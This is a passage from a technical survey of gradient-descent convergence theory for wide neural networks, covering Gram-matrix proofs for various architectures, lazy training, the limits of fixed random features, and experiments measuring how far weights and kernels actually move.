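A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of an image. Du, Lee and colleagues prove convergence for a convolutional residual network whose width is polynomial in n, L, 1/λ_L and the number of patches p.

In the recursion, each pair of images now has a p-by-p matrix, with one entry for every pair of positions. The last step keeps only the diagonal entries, because each position has its own random output weights and the products of weights from different positions average to zero. The limiting Gram matrix is therefore a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each position, that compare the images at that position.

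It is enough if one position's matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue. But distinct images do not guarantee this, or even that the sum has one. Suppose four images differ only in two pixels, each of which is either black or white, and that the pixels are so far apart that no neuron in the last hidden layer receives signals from both. The network's output is then a function of the first pixel plus a function of the second, so

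f(black, black) + f(white, white) = f(black, white) + f(white, black)

for any weights. Labels of 1, 1, 0 and 0 are impossible to fit, and H has a zero eigenvalue. With patches three pixels wide, each layer extends a neuron's view by one pixel on either side, so the network has to be deep enough to connect any pixels whose combination matters.

### Networks that reuse their weights

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weight matrix at every step. Reading L elements is much like passing through L layers, but two parts of the proof for deep networks fail in the recurrent case. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song handled this case in an earlier paper of about 80 pages, and they describe their 30-page proof for ordinary deep networks as a simplified version of the recurrent proof.

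Recurrent networks complicate the proof in two ways. First, they use the same weight matrix at every step, so the derivative with respect to that matrix is the sum of the derivatives for the individual steps, and the Gram matrix H also contains inner products between different steps. H is therefore no longer a sum of one positive semidefinite matrix per layer, and a proof cannot simply keep one and drop the rest. Second, the signal at the second step already depends on the random matrix that is about to act on it, whereas each layer of an ordinary network has new random weights that are independent of everything below. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that this dependence complicates every induction over layers.

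Equilibrium models repeat a single layer until its output stops changing. The hidden output z solves

z = σ((γ/√m)Wz + Ux),

where U is a second weight matrix and γ a fixed constant. If σ has slope at most 1, a unique solution exists whenever q = γ‖W‖/√m is below 1. For a random square matrix ‖W‖ is about 2√m, so γ must be below ½.

Implicit differentiation gives the rows of the Jacobian. A change in W or U affects z directly, and that effect is then amplified by the inverse of I − (γ/√m)DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. Since every pass multiplies a change by at most q, the total amplification is at most 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), which is finite even though the depth is infinite.

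In addition, q must stay below 1 throughout training, because otherwise the equilibrium may cease to exist. The continuity argument must therefore cover ‖W‖ as well as the smallest eigenvalue. A wide network meets the condition on q fairly easily, because the combined movement of the weights stays bounded as m grows, while the gap between ‖W‖ and its limit √m/γ grows like √m.

### Graph networks

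Graph networks make predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another. A simple version with one hidden layer first averages each node's input x_i with its neighbours' inputs to get x̃_i. It then applies Du and colleagues' two-layer formula to x̃_i, so its Gram matrix is the two-layer matrix with x̃_i in place of x_i.

After the averaged inputs are rescaled to length 1, the two-layer theorem applies and its proof is unchanged. The condition on the data now applies to the averaged inputs, no two of which may be parallel. Three nodes linked only to each other violate this condition because they all have the same average, however different their own inputs are. The network must therefore give them the same prediction, and λ0 is zero.

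Repeated averaging makes this worse because, on a connected graph, it pulls all nodes towards a common value. The differences between them shrink exponentially with the number of rounds, much as they do in a deep softplus network. Passing each node's own input along separately avoids the problem, for the same reason that skip connections do.

### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network learns to satisfy a differential equation. Suppose f should solve Δf = g, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to the inputs. At each of n chosen points, the error is now the residual r_i = Δf(x_i) − g(x_i), and further residuals measure how well f matches given values on the boundary. With the squared loss, gradient flow gives

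dr/dt = −H(t)r,

where H is the Gram matrix of the derivatives of the residuals with respect to the weights. This equation is exact, even for a nonlinear differential equation, although H then also depends on the current values of f.

For a network with one hidden layer,

Δf(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ‖w_r‖² σ″(w_r·x).

With the ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink. Small changes in the weights then do not change the residuals at the interior points, so the part of H for those points is zero however wide the network is. The proof therefore needs a smoother activation function that also has a third derivative, because differentiating this formula with respect to w_r produces σ‴.

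Another difficulty is that the factor ‖w_r‖² makes each neuron's contribution to H grow with the fourth power of ‖w_r‖ or faster. Gaussian weight vectors can be arbitrarily long, so these contributions are unbounded and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies at initialization. A proof has to show separately that very long weight vectors are too rare to matter. It can then follow the original plan, as the 2026 convergence proof for stochastic Adam on these networks does.

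## What a nearly constant Gram matrix can and cannot explain

Most convergence proofs so far keep H(t) close to its starting value, so the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. One can then calculate how fast a very wide network fits a given set of labels, and bound its error on new inputs. But the hidden neurons barely change in this setting, and there are good reasons to doubt that the networks people use in practice train this way.

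### Labels that are easy to fit

Du and colleagues' bound contains only the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, so it gives the same rate for all labels. Arora and colleagues use all the eigenvalues. They start from small weights, which makes the initial predictions almost zero, and assume a network wide enough for H(k) to stay near H∞. The predictions then nearly follow the linear model from the beginning, with H∞ as the fixed matrix and u(0) = 0, so u(k) − y = −(I − ηH∞)^k y. Let v_1, …, v_n be the eigenvectors of H∞, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and λ_1, …, λ_n their eigenvalues. Each step multiplies the part of the error along v_i by 1 − ηλ_i, so

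‖u(k) − y‖² = Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)².

The number v_i·y measures how much of the label vector lies along v_i. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are easy to fit.

For two inputs with inner product 0.8, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 0.818 along (1, 1) and 0.182 along (1, −1). With η = 1 and both labels equal to 1, each step multiplies the error by 0.182, leaving practically nothing after ten steps. If the labels are 1 and −1, the factor is 0.818, and 13% of the error remains after ten steps. The eigenvalues can differ much more in larger datasets. Wu, Du and Ward's correlated inputs had eigenvalues between about 0.033 and 291. With η = 1/291, a single step removes an error along the top eigenvector, while an error along the bottom one takes about 8,800 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

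Arora and colleagues prove that the true error ‖u(k) − y‖ stays within ε of the formula's value at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. They need starting weights with a standard deviation κ of at most order εδ/√n, and a width of order n⁷/(λ0⁴κ²δ⁴ε²). With the largest permitted κ, this comes to

n⁸/(λ0⁴δ⁶ε⁴).

The formula therefore describes a given network only until its error falls to about ε. Halving ε multiplies the required width by 16. Du and colleagues' theorem still guarantees convergence below that level, but only at the slowest rate.

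The formula explains why random labels take longer to fit. If every label is +1 or −1 at random, each (v_i·y)² has an expected value of 1, so the labels are spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, most of which have small eigenvalues. The entries of H∞ are large for similar inputs, so its top eigenvectors tend to give similar inputs similar values. True labels tend to do the same, so they should lie more along those eigenvectors. Arora and colleagues checked this on two classes of CIFAR-10 and two classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The eigenvalues fell off quickly, the true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, and the random labels were spread almost evenly. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and was slowest on a third set of labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

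### A bound on the test error

The same decomposition gives a bound for new examples. Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution. Take a loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and never changes by more than the prediction does. If the network is wide enough and starts from small enough weights, then after enough steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on a new example is at most

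√(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n) + a term of order √(log(n/(λ0δ))/n).

For labels of ±1, the same expression bounds the fraction of new examples that the network misclassifies. The expression does not include the network's width, but the theorem applies only if the network is wide enough.

The main term comes from the distance that the weights travel. Their combined movement is at most about B = √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y), as the account of the proof showed. So the trained network belongs to the set of networks within distance B of the random start, and the question is how well the members of this set could fit pure noise. Let z be a list of n random signs. In the linear approximation, a change Δ in the weights changes the predictions by JΔ. The largest possible value of zᵀJΔ is B‖Jᵀz‖. The average of ‖Jᵀz‖² over the random signs is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, about n/2, so per example the set can match noise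 to the extent of at most about

(B/n)√(n/2) = B/√(2n).

This quantity is called the Rademacher complexity. By a standard theorem, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus a small term. The training loss is practically zero, so the test loss is at most about √(2B²/n) plus that small term.

The quadratic form yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the sum of (v_i·y)²/λ_i over the eigenvectors v_i of H∞, so labels that are slow to fit also make the bound larger. For random ±1 labels, the expected value of the quadratic form is Σ 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues average ½, so this sum is at least 2n, and the quantity under the bound's square root is at least 4 on average. A bound of 2 is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1, as it must be for random labels. When Arora and colleagues replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the bound's main term and the measured test error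 both rose.

They also identify functions that the network can learn. If y_i = α(β·x_i)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, then

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖^p

for any number of examples. The power series for H∞ shows why. It contains the p-th power of x_i·x_j with some coefficient c_p, and this term alone gives yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y ≤ α²‖β‖^(2p)/c_p. With α = 1, that is 4‖β‖² for a linear function and 2π‖β‖⁴ for a quadratic one. The series has no odd powers above the first, and a network without thresholds cannot represent them anyway, because f(x) − f(−x) is always linear. Sums of learnable functions are also learnable, which covers cos(β·x) − 1, for example.

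For inputs of length 1, these bounds usually depend on the dimension, although they look independent of it. If x points in a random direction, β·x is typically about ‖β‖/√d. For labels of ordinary size, ‖β‖ must therefore be around √d, and yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y can grow like d^p. In 100 dimensions, the main term of the bound falls to 0.1 at about 80,000 examples for a linear function and about 12.6 million for a quadratic one.

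### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argue in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that a nearly constant Gram matrix has little to do with neural networks or with having many weights. They call training "lazy" when the model follows its linear approximation throughout, and they trace this to the scale of the model's output.

Their criterion compares two rates of change. Let b be the rate at which the Jacobian J changes as the weights move. A gradient step of size η moves the weights by about η‖J‖‖u − y‖, which changes J by a fraction of at most about ηb‖u − y‖. The same step lowers the loss by a fraction of about 2η‖J‖². The loss can therefore disappear before J has changed much if

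b‖u(0) − y‖/‖J‖²

is far below 1. Now multiply the model's output by a factor A, and arrange for the initial predictions to be zero. Both b and ‖J‖ grow by the factor A, so the ratio falls like 1/A. Any smooth model becomes lazy if A is large enough.

A model with one weight and one training example shows this. Its prediction is A(w² − 1), the weight starts at w = 1, and the label is 1. The model fits the label when w = √(1 + 1/A). Its Gram matrix is the number 4A²w², which training multiplies by 1 + 1/A, so it doubles when A = 1 and grows by 1% when A = 100.

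Chizat and colleagues prove that for large A the weights move only a distance of order 1/A, and that the predictions stay within order 1/A of those of the linear approximation. If the rows of J are linearly independent at the start, the error goes to zero exponentially. If the model has too few weights for the rows to be independent, lazy training still converges quickly, but to a local minimum that is generally not the best one. Montanari and Zhong used the same effect when they enlarged the output, which let them reduce the number of weights to nearly n. Larger starting weights also have this effect, because when both layers learn, doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four.

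### Why the scaling 1/√m freezes the features

For two-layer networks, the factor in front of the sum determines whether training becomes lazy as the width grows. Let f(x) = g Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x) for a smooth activation function σ and some factor g. With independent random weights whose contributions average zero, the ratio above is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(mg).

With g = 1/√m, as in Du and colleagues' network, both terms go to zero as the network gets wider. If g is 1/m instead, the second term stays at 1, so the argument gives no reason to expect lazy training.

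The earlier example of a single input of length 1 with label 1 shows the difference. With the factor 1/√m, each active neuron moved by only 2/√m and H barely changed. With the factor 1/m, each neuron contributes far less to the output, so it has to move a much larger distance, D. A quarter of all neurons are active with a_r = +1, and together they raise the output by D/4. Another quarter are active with a_r = −1. They start at an average distance of 0.8 from the boundary and switch off when they reach it, so together they can add at most 0.2. The total has to be 1, so D is about 3.2, whatever the width. Nearly every active neuron with a_r = −1 starts closer to the boundary than that and switches off. So H, multiplied by m to make the two cases comparable, falls from ½ to ¼, whether the network has 10,000 neurons or a million.

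People call the functions that the hidden neurons compute the network's features. When hardly any neuron switches, the trained network is approximately

f(x) = f_0(x) + (1/√m) Σ_r a_r (w_r − w_r(0))·x, summing over the neurons that were on for x at the start,

where f_0 is the network before training. This is a linear regression on md features, and the random starting weights fixed all of these features before the network saw any data.

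Chizat and colleagues tested whether this does any harm. They generated labels with a "teacher" network of three neurons in 100 dimensions and trained larger networks on them. The test error rose as they added neurons with the factor 1/√m, but stayed close to zero with 1/m. In another experiment, they trained networks of 50 neurons on 1000 examples with increasingly large starting weights. The test error rose until it matched that of the linear approximation.

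They also trained widened versions of two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with A = 10⁷, where no neuron changed its on/off state.

| Network | Test accuracy, normal training | Test accuracy, lazy training | Training accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Linear methods with other fixed features reach 82% to 84% on the same data, so lazy training did worse than methods that learn no features. However, the last column shows that the lazy networks had not fitted their training images, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very small eigenvalues, which make training extremely slow. Some of the gap may therefore come from unfinished training and not from the fixed features. A linearised convolutional network with a specially designed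 architecture had reached 77.4%. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks with standard starting weights become lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi raise a related doubt about what the convergence theorems explain. About n random neurons can fit any labels through the output weights alone, so zero training error at the widths in Du and colleagues' theorem does not show that the hidden layer has learned anything. They add that practical networks often have far fewer neurons in each hidden layer than training examples, and that a theory must cover such networks to go beyond kernel methods, i.e. linear regression on fixed features.

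### What fixed features cannot learn

A model with fixed features can fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proved that such models perform poorly even when a single ReLU neuron generates the labels. Gradient methods can learn such a neuron by training one neuron directly.

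Their simplest case is a linear target w*·x with ‖w*‖ = 1 and Gaussian inputs. We approximate the target by a linear combination of m functions w_r·x, where the vectors w_r are random. These vectors span an m-dimensional subspace, and the projection of w* onto it has average squared length m/d. If m is at most d/2, the mean squared error is at least ¼ with high probability, whatever the coefficients.

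For a ReLU neuron, the cost is exponential. Take m features chosen without knowledge of the target, and suppose that a combination of them with coefficients c_r approximates max(0, w*·x + b*) with a mean squared error of at most 1/50. For a weight vector of length d³ and a suitable b*, Yehudai and Shamir show that, with high probability,

m × max_r |c_r| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. So either the number of features or the size of the coefficients grows exponentially with the dimension. If each feature is a function of random projections of x, as in a randomly initialised network of any depth, this holds for every w* of that length. A second theorem allows almost any features, including the on/off features of lazy training, but guarantees only that some w* is hard.

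The proof uses a zigzag function of w·x, with ‖w‖ = d, that goes up and down many times over the typical range of w·x. For any fixed function, the squared correlation with this zigzag, averaged over directions of w, is exponentially small in d, so the two are almost uncorrelated for most directions. A combination of fixed features with moderate coefficients therefore cannot approximate the zigzag. But the zigzag is a constant plus a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons with coefficients of at most 2. Such combinations cannot approximate every one of these neurons well, because the weighted sum of the approximations would then approximate the zigzag.

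The theorem requires a very accurate fit. With ‖w*‖ = d³, the input to the neuron is typically of order d³, so a squared error of 1/50 is of order 1/d⁶ relative to the squared input. In 100 dimensions, that is less than one part in a trillion. The result rules out a general explanation based on fixed features, but it doesn't show that such features fail to reach ordinary levels of accuracy.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculate the error that remains at ordinary accuracy. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, so each coordinate is of order 1. In the first case, the network has unlimited data and m neurons, where m lies between d^p and d^(p+1). If only the output weights are trained, the model can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree p. The linear approximation for the first-layer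 weights reaches degree p + 1, but it has d times as many trained weights. With the same number of trained weights, the two models do equally well.

With fewer than about d^(p+1) examples, no kernel method whose kernel depends only on the angle between the inputs can learn more than the degree-p part of the target. The neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network is of this type at any depth, so adding layers does not remove the limit. Learning x_1³ − 3x_1 takes about d³ examples, or a million in 100 dimensions, even though the function depends on only one coordinate. This agrees with the earlier calculation from Arora and colleagues' bound, in which a polynomial of degree p needed on the order of d^p examples. The limit does not apply to convolutional networks, because their kernels also depend on which pixels are neighbours.

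These results apply to a single ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1. When the ReLU's argument is close to a standard Gaussian, we can split the variance of the neuron's output by polynomial degree. The table shows the share of that variance that a kernel method must leave unexplained. The ranges hold in the limit of large d.

| Number of examples | For d = 100 | Highest degree that helps | Variance left unexplained |
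|---|---|---|---|
| between d and d² | 10² to 10⁴ | 1 | 27% |
| between d² and d⁴ | 10⁴ to 10⁸ | 2 | 3.3% |
| between d⁴ and d⁶ | 10⁸ to 10¹² | 4 | 1.4% |

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a single neuron learns this target efficiently, so fixed features are at a disadvantage here. The disadvantage for this target is modest once there are more than d² examples, but it is much larger for functions with no low-degree part. In their simulations, random features predicted a simple quadratic function in up to 100 dimensions no better than a constant did, and the linear approximation for the first layer failed in the same way on a cubic function.

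Uniform inputs are also a hard case for kernels. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace, the dimension of that subspace may replace d. Real photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, so their exponents could be much milder than the table implies.

### Proofs that let the Gram matrix move

Razborov accepts that the criticism of these theorems as irrelevant to practice has some merit, but replies that there is little to replace them. For regression, the evidence of convergence outside this regime is "either fragmentary or empirical at best". Mathematicians usually approach a hard problem by building tools on tractable cases, and a nearly constant Gram matrix is such a case. This is a good defence of the theorems as mathematics, but they still don't explain networks whose features change. Razborov's own simulations suggest that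 convergence extends much further than the proofs cover, since the smallest eigenvalue of H stayed well above zero in networks far too narrow for any of the proofs to apply.

In principle, a convergence proof only needs the smallest eigenvalue of H to stay above some positive number, so H itself can change. In the one-weight model with A = 1, H doubles during training but never falls below its starting value of 4. It is hard to find such a lower bound without knowing what values the weights will take.

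**Mean-field limits.** With the factor 1/m, the network's output is an average over its neurons. As m grows, one can replace the neurons by a probability distribution over their weights, and gradient descent becomes a partial differential equation for this distribution. The output is linear in the distribution, so the squared loss is convex in it. Convexity alone does not guarantee that training reaches the global optimum, because training can only move neurons gradually and cannot place new ones wherever they would help. As Chizat and colleagues recount, Chizat and Bach had shown earlier in 2018 that training nevertheless reaches the global optimum in the infinite-width limit if the starting weights are diverse enough. The weights may change a lot in this limit, as in the single-input example where half of the active neurons switch off. However, the theory does not cover finite networks,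 and it gives neither a sufficient width nor a number of steps, whereas Du and colleagues' theorem gives both.

**The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.** Liu, Zhu and Belkin's framework, mentioned at the beginning, requires only that

‖∇Φ‖² ≥ 2μΦ

for some μ > 0 in the region that training can reach. By the earlier bound on the combined movement, with μ in place of λ_min, it is enough to check the condition within a distance ‖u(0) − y‖/√μ of the start. But someone still has to find μ, and for wide networks the standard method is to show that J changes slowly, which brings back the nearly constant Gram matrix. Training can also enter regions where the error falls more slowly than exponentially, and there no fixed μ works.

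Quynh Nguyen and Marco Mondelli proved in 2020 that gradient descent can fit the training data of a deep network with only one wide layer, directly after the input, if the later layers get no wider towards the output. Let F be the matrix of the first hidden layer's outputs, with one row per example. If the layer has at least n neurons, the rows of F can be linearly independent. The norm of the gradient with respect to the next weight matrix is then at least the product of ‖u − y‖, the smallest singular value of F, the smallest singular values of the later weight matrices, and powers of the smallest slope of the activation function. The proof keeps these factors away from zero and does not require H to stay constant. It excludes the ReLU, whose slope can be zero, and requires starting weights for which the initial error is small compared with these factors. With LeCun's initialization, the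 wide layer needs on the order of n² neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's objection applies here too, since a layer with n or more neurons could fit the data with its own weights fixed.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a much larger family of networks, including multi-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It shows that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point from almost every starting point. The permitted step size depends on the network's depth and narrowest parts instead of its largest width.

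The argument requires the network's building blocks to be analytic, which means that they equal a convergent power series around every point. Tanh and the attention layers of transformers are analytic, but the ReLU is not. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random point hits with probability zero. For analytic networks, the determinant of H is an analytic function of the weights, so if H is invertible for one choice of weights, it is invertible for almost all of them. Wang uses arguments of this kind to prove an inequality like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition at almost every point, and shows that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum.

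The constant in Wang's inequality depends on the current weights, so the theorem gives no uniform rate. In the one-neuron network from the beginning, for example, a ReLU makes H zero for every negative weight w. Softplus, log(1 + e^w), makes H positive everywhere, but at w = −10 H is only 2 × 10⁻⁹, and gradient flow takes about 22,000 units of time to leave the flat region. The theorem also guarantees only that the weights reach the neighbourhood of a stationary point, while Du and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero.

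**Gauss–Newton at fixed width.** Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, split training into many small problems. They treat the network as a function u on a whole region of inputs and want to minimise some strongly convex quantity E[u], such as the mean squared distance to a target function. Given the current function u_k, the next one minimises

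‖u − u_k‖²/(2τ) + E[u]

over the functions that the network can represent. A small τ keeps the new function close to the old one. Near the current weights, the functions that the network can represent form a smooth curved surface. A flow of Gauss–Newton type in the weights follows the steepest descent on this surface. Under the theorem's conditions, the quantity to minimise is strongly convex along the shortest paths within the surface, so the flow converges exponentially to the solution of each small problem. Zheng and colleagues then bound how the errors from successive problems add up, and conclude that the network ends up near the global minimum.

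The width is fixed and the rate does not depend on the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, but the theorem assumes much of what Du and colleagues had to prove. It assumes that the network can approximate the exact solution of each small problem to a given precision. The new weights must also lie near the old ones, which Zheng and colleagues derive from a small τ and the assumption that distant weights do not produce nearly the same function. The columns of the Jacobian, which describe how each weight affects u, must be linearly independent, whereas Du and colleagues need independent rows. The columns cannot be independent if the network has more weights than training examples and the loss depends only on those examples.

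## What experiments show

The theorem in Du et al. (2018) requires more neurons than any computer can hold, so nobody can test it at the widths it covers. Researchers can still use experiments to check the mechanism in its proof and to find how narrow a network can be before training fails.

### The original experiment

Du and colleagues drew 1000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1000 dimensions and drew a label for each from a standard Gaussian. They then initialized networks of several widths randomly, as in the theorem, and trained them for 100 steps of gradient descent with a fixed step size.

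The experiments recorded the training error, the share of the mn neuron–input pairs whose on/off state had changed since the start of training, and the largest distance any weight vector had moved. In wider networks the error fell faster, a smaller share of pairs had switched and the weights had moved less. These results agree with the proof. Du and colleagues suggest that the error falls faster because H(t) is more stable in a wider network and so has a larger smallest eigenvalue. This is plausible, but they report no eigenvalues.

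For 1000 random inputs in 1000 dimensions, λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, is close to ¼. The power series for H∞ begins with ¼XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the inputs. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ range from almost 0 to about 4. The higher powers add about ¼ in nearly every direction, because the inner products between different inputs are small. The eigenvalues of H∞ therefore lie roughly between ¼ and 1¼.

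With λ0 = ¼, the theorem requires at least 2.6 × 10²⁰ neurons, each with 1000 weights, even if δ is close to 1. The experiment used far fewer neurons, so the theorem does not cover it.

The step size in the experiment must also have been much larger than the proof allows. The proof's limit is λ0/(4n²), or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and after 100 steps of that size, even the part of the error that shrinks fastest would have fallen by less than one part in 100,000. In the linear model with the fixed matrix H∞, a step size of 0.8 is safe and removes at least a fifth of the error per step, leaving at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the initial error after 100 steps.

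The experiment supports the mechanism, but not the bound on the width. Its data are also very easy to fit, because random inputs in this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

### How few neurons are enough

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi looked for the point at which training starts to fail. They used n = 100 random inputs of length 1 with Gaussian labels and varied both the width m and the dimension d up to 25. For every combination they trained ten networks from different random starts, and they repeated the experiment with n = 200. They used both ReLU and softplus activations. A run counted as a success if ‖u − y‖ fell below 0.25% of ‖y‖ within 15,000 steps.

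Gradient descent began to succeed close to the curve md = n, where the network has exactly as many trained weights as labels. The boundary was sharper for n = 200. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggest that slightly more than n weights may be enough for random data. For n = 100 and d = 20, that means just over five neurons, while their ReLU theorem requires n⁴/d³ = 12,500, ignoring constant factors.

These networks are tiny, and a run that reaches 0.25% within the time limit might not converge to zero. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also note that the boundary could differ for the worst possible inputs.

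Razborov used larger networks and a much stricter test. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, the labels were Gaussian, and training changed only the first layer. A run succeeded if the loss fell by a factor of between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴. If the error ever rose from one step to the next, Razborov stopped the run and counted it as a failure.

For each run, Razborov counted the neuron–input pairs that switched at least once and compared the smallest eigenvalue of H at the start and end. The table gives averages.

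| Examples n | Neurons m | Weights per example | Pairs that switched | Smallest eigenvalue, end ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1000 | 1000 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 100 | 7.6% | 0.91 |
| 1000 | 500 | 50 | 11% | 0.84 |
| 1000 | 100 | 10 | 23% | 0.73 |
| 2000 | 100 | 5 | 30% | 0.64 |
| 3000 | 100 | 3.3 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 4000 | 100 | 2.5 | 37% | 0.49 |
| 5000 | 100 | 2 | 42% | 0.36 |

All these runs converged, although some of the larger ones needed a smaller step size. Each row up to n = 2000 had ten runs, and the next three rows had six, three and one. With 100 neurons, the single run on 5000 examples took 28,217 steps, while the runs on 1000 examples took about 1,840 on average.

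In the lower half of the table, between a quarter and two fifths of the pairs switch, so the features change a lot and training is clearly not lazy. But the smallest eigenvalue still ends at more than a third of its starting value. In the few runs where Razborov tracked the eigenvalue throughout, it never dipped and then recovered, so its final value is probably a fair estimate of its minimum.

Razborov's bound on the share of pairs that switch is of order (n/(md))^(1/3). With 1000 examples, and ignoring constants, this gives 22% for 1000 neurons and 46% for 100. The measured share is about a third of the bound for 1000 neurons and about half of it for 100. The proof's bound on the number of switches is therefore fairly close, but its bound on the damage they could do is much looser, because it has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of them.

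### A case where training fails

Razborov also tried to choose labels that would make training difficult. In one test, the initial error lay entirely along the eigenvector of H(0) with the smallest eigenvalue, and in another it lay in a direction where H(0) acts strongly. Neither choice of labels made a significant difference.

Gradient descent sometimes failed when the whole initial error was on a single example. With 100 neurons and 1000 examples, 19 of 20 runs still converged, but with 2000 examples, all ten runs failed. Making the step size ten times smaller did not prevent these failures, and an even smaller step size did not help in a further experiment.

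After rescaling to Du and colleagues' network, the error on that one example was √2000, or about 45, compared with a typical error of about 1.2 on an example with ordinary labels. The prediction was too high. About 25 neurons are on for the example and have a_r = −1. If this were the only example, each of them would have to move by about 17 to correct the error, while a starting weight vector is only about 10 long. Movements this large also change the predictions on the other 1999 examples.

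The failures occurred with five weights per example, which is enough to fit the labels in principle. The number of weights alone therefore does not predict whether gradient descent succeeds for every choice of labels. Existing proofs for this setting also do not cover this test, because they require more neurons than examples.

### How far the weights move

The linear model from the account of the proof, with H fixed at H∞, predicts a combined movement of

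√((y − u(0))ᵀ(H∞)⁻¹(y − u(0))),

which does not depend on the width. For random inputs, the power series gives a good estimate of this number. It is about 18 for 100 examples in 100 dimensions, and about 66 for 1000 examples.

Razborov's network has no factor 1/√m and its labels are larger by √m, so its weights move exactly as far as those in Du and colleagues' network. The average measured movements were:

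| Neurons m | 100 examples | 1000 examples | Per neuron, 1000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 18 | 66 | 66/√m |
| 1000 | 18.3 | 69.2 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 18.6 | 72.3 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 17.8 | 74.7 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 18.7 | 79.3 | 7.9 |

The last column is the root-mean-square movement of a single neuron. It falls almost exactly like 1/√m, as in the proof.

The linear model predicts the neurons' movement surprisingly well for narrow networks. With 100 neurons and 1000 examples, each neuron moves by 7.9 on average, most of its starting length of about 10, and 23% of the pairs switch, yet the model underestimates the movement by only about 16%. Evidently, a model with a fixed H can predict some quantities fairly well even when H changes considerably. Random inputs and labels are a favourable case, however, since the labels have no pattern for the features to adapt to.

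### Very wide networks on photographs

The first large comparison on real images gave encouraging results for the linear model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. They measured how much each weight matrix and the Gram matrix changed, relative to its initial size.

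The relative change fell like 1/√m in the first and last layers and like 1/m in the layers between them. The rates differ because each inner layer has m² weights, so the length of its initial weight vector grows like m, compared with √m for the outer layers. If the combined movement of a layer's weights stays about the same as the network gets wider, dividing it by these lengths gives the two rates.

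The change in the Gram matrix fell almost like 1/m, faster than the proven bound of 1/√m. This might not continue at larger widths, since the single-example calculation for a ReLU network gave a change of order 1/√m. The random difference between H(0) and H∞ also falls like 1/√m. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that the linear model predicts training better with the network's own initial matrix than with the infinite-width limit.

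Lee and colleagues also compared whole training runs with the linear approximation of each network. A network with five hidden layers of 2048 neurons, trained on 256 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, closely followed its approximation in loss, individual predictions and individual weights. A wide residual network with 1024 channels in every layer, trained on all 50,000 images with the squared loss, did the same. They concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may train this way.

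That conclusion was too optimistic. They used step sizes small enough to keep training close to gradient flow, and a specially widened residual network. They also found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with the number of training examples, and that closing it again requires a wider network. With the cross-entropy loss, the two can differ greatly late in training because the predictions keep growing.

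The review *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that more usual training settings, such as a large learning rate or momentum, move the weights further from their initial values. The gap between the real network and its linear approximation is then significant, and the real network performs better.

### The kernel in ordinary image networks

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel in networks trained in the usual way. Their main example was ResNet20, a residual network with 20 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They defined the distance between two Gram matrices A and B as

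1 − tr(AB)/(‖A‖_F ‖B‖_F),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The distance is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other, so it ignores changes in overall size.

The kernel moved fast during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then slowed down but kept moving at a roughly constant speed. The same thing happened in a run with a constant learning rate, so this pattern was not simply due to the learning rate falling late in training. Results were similar for a wide residual network and a simple convolutional network.

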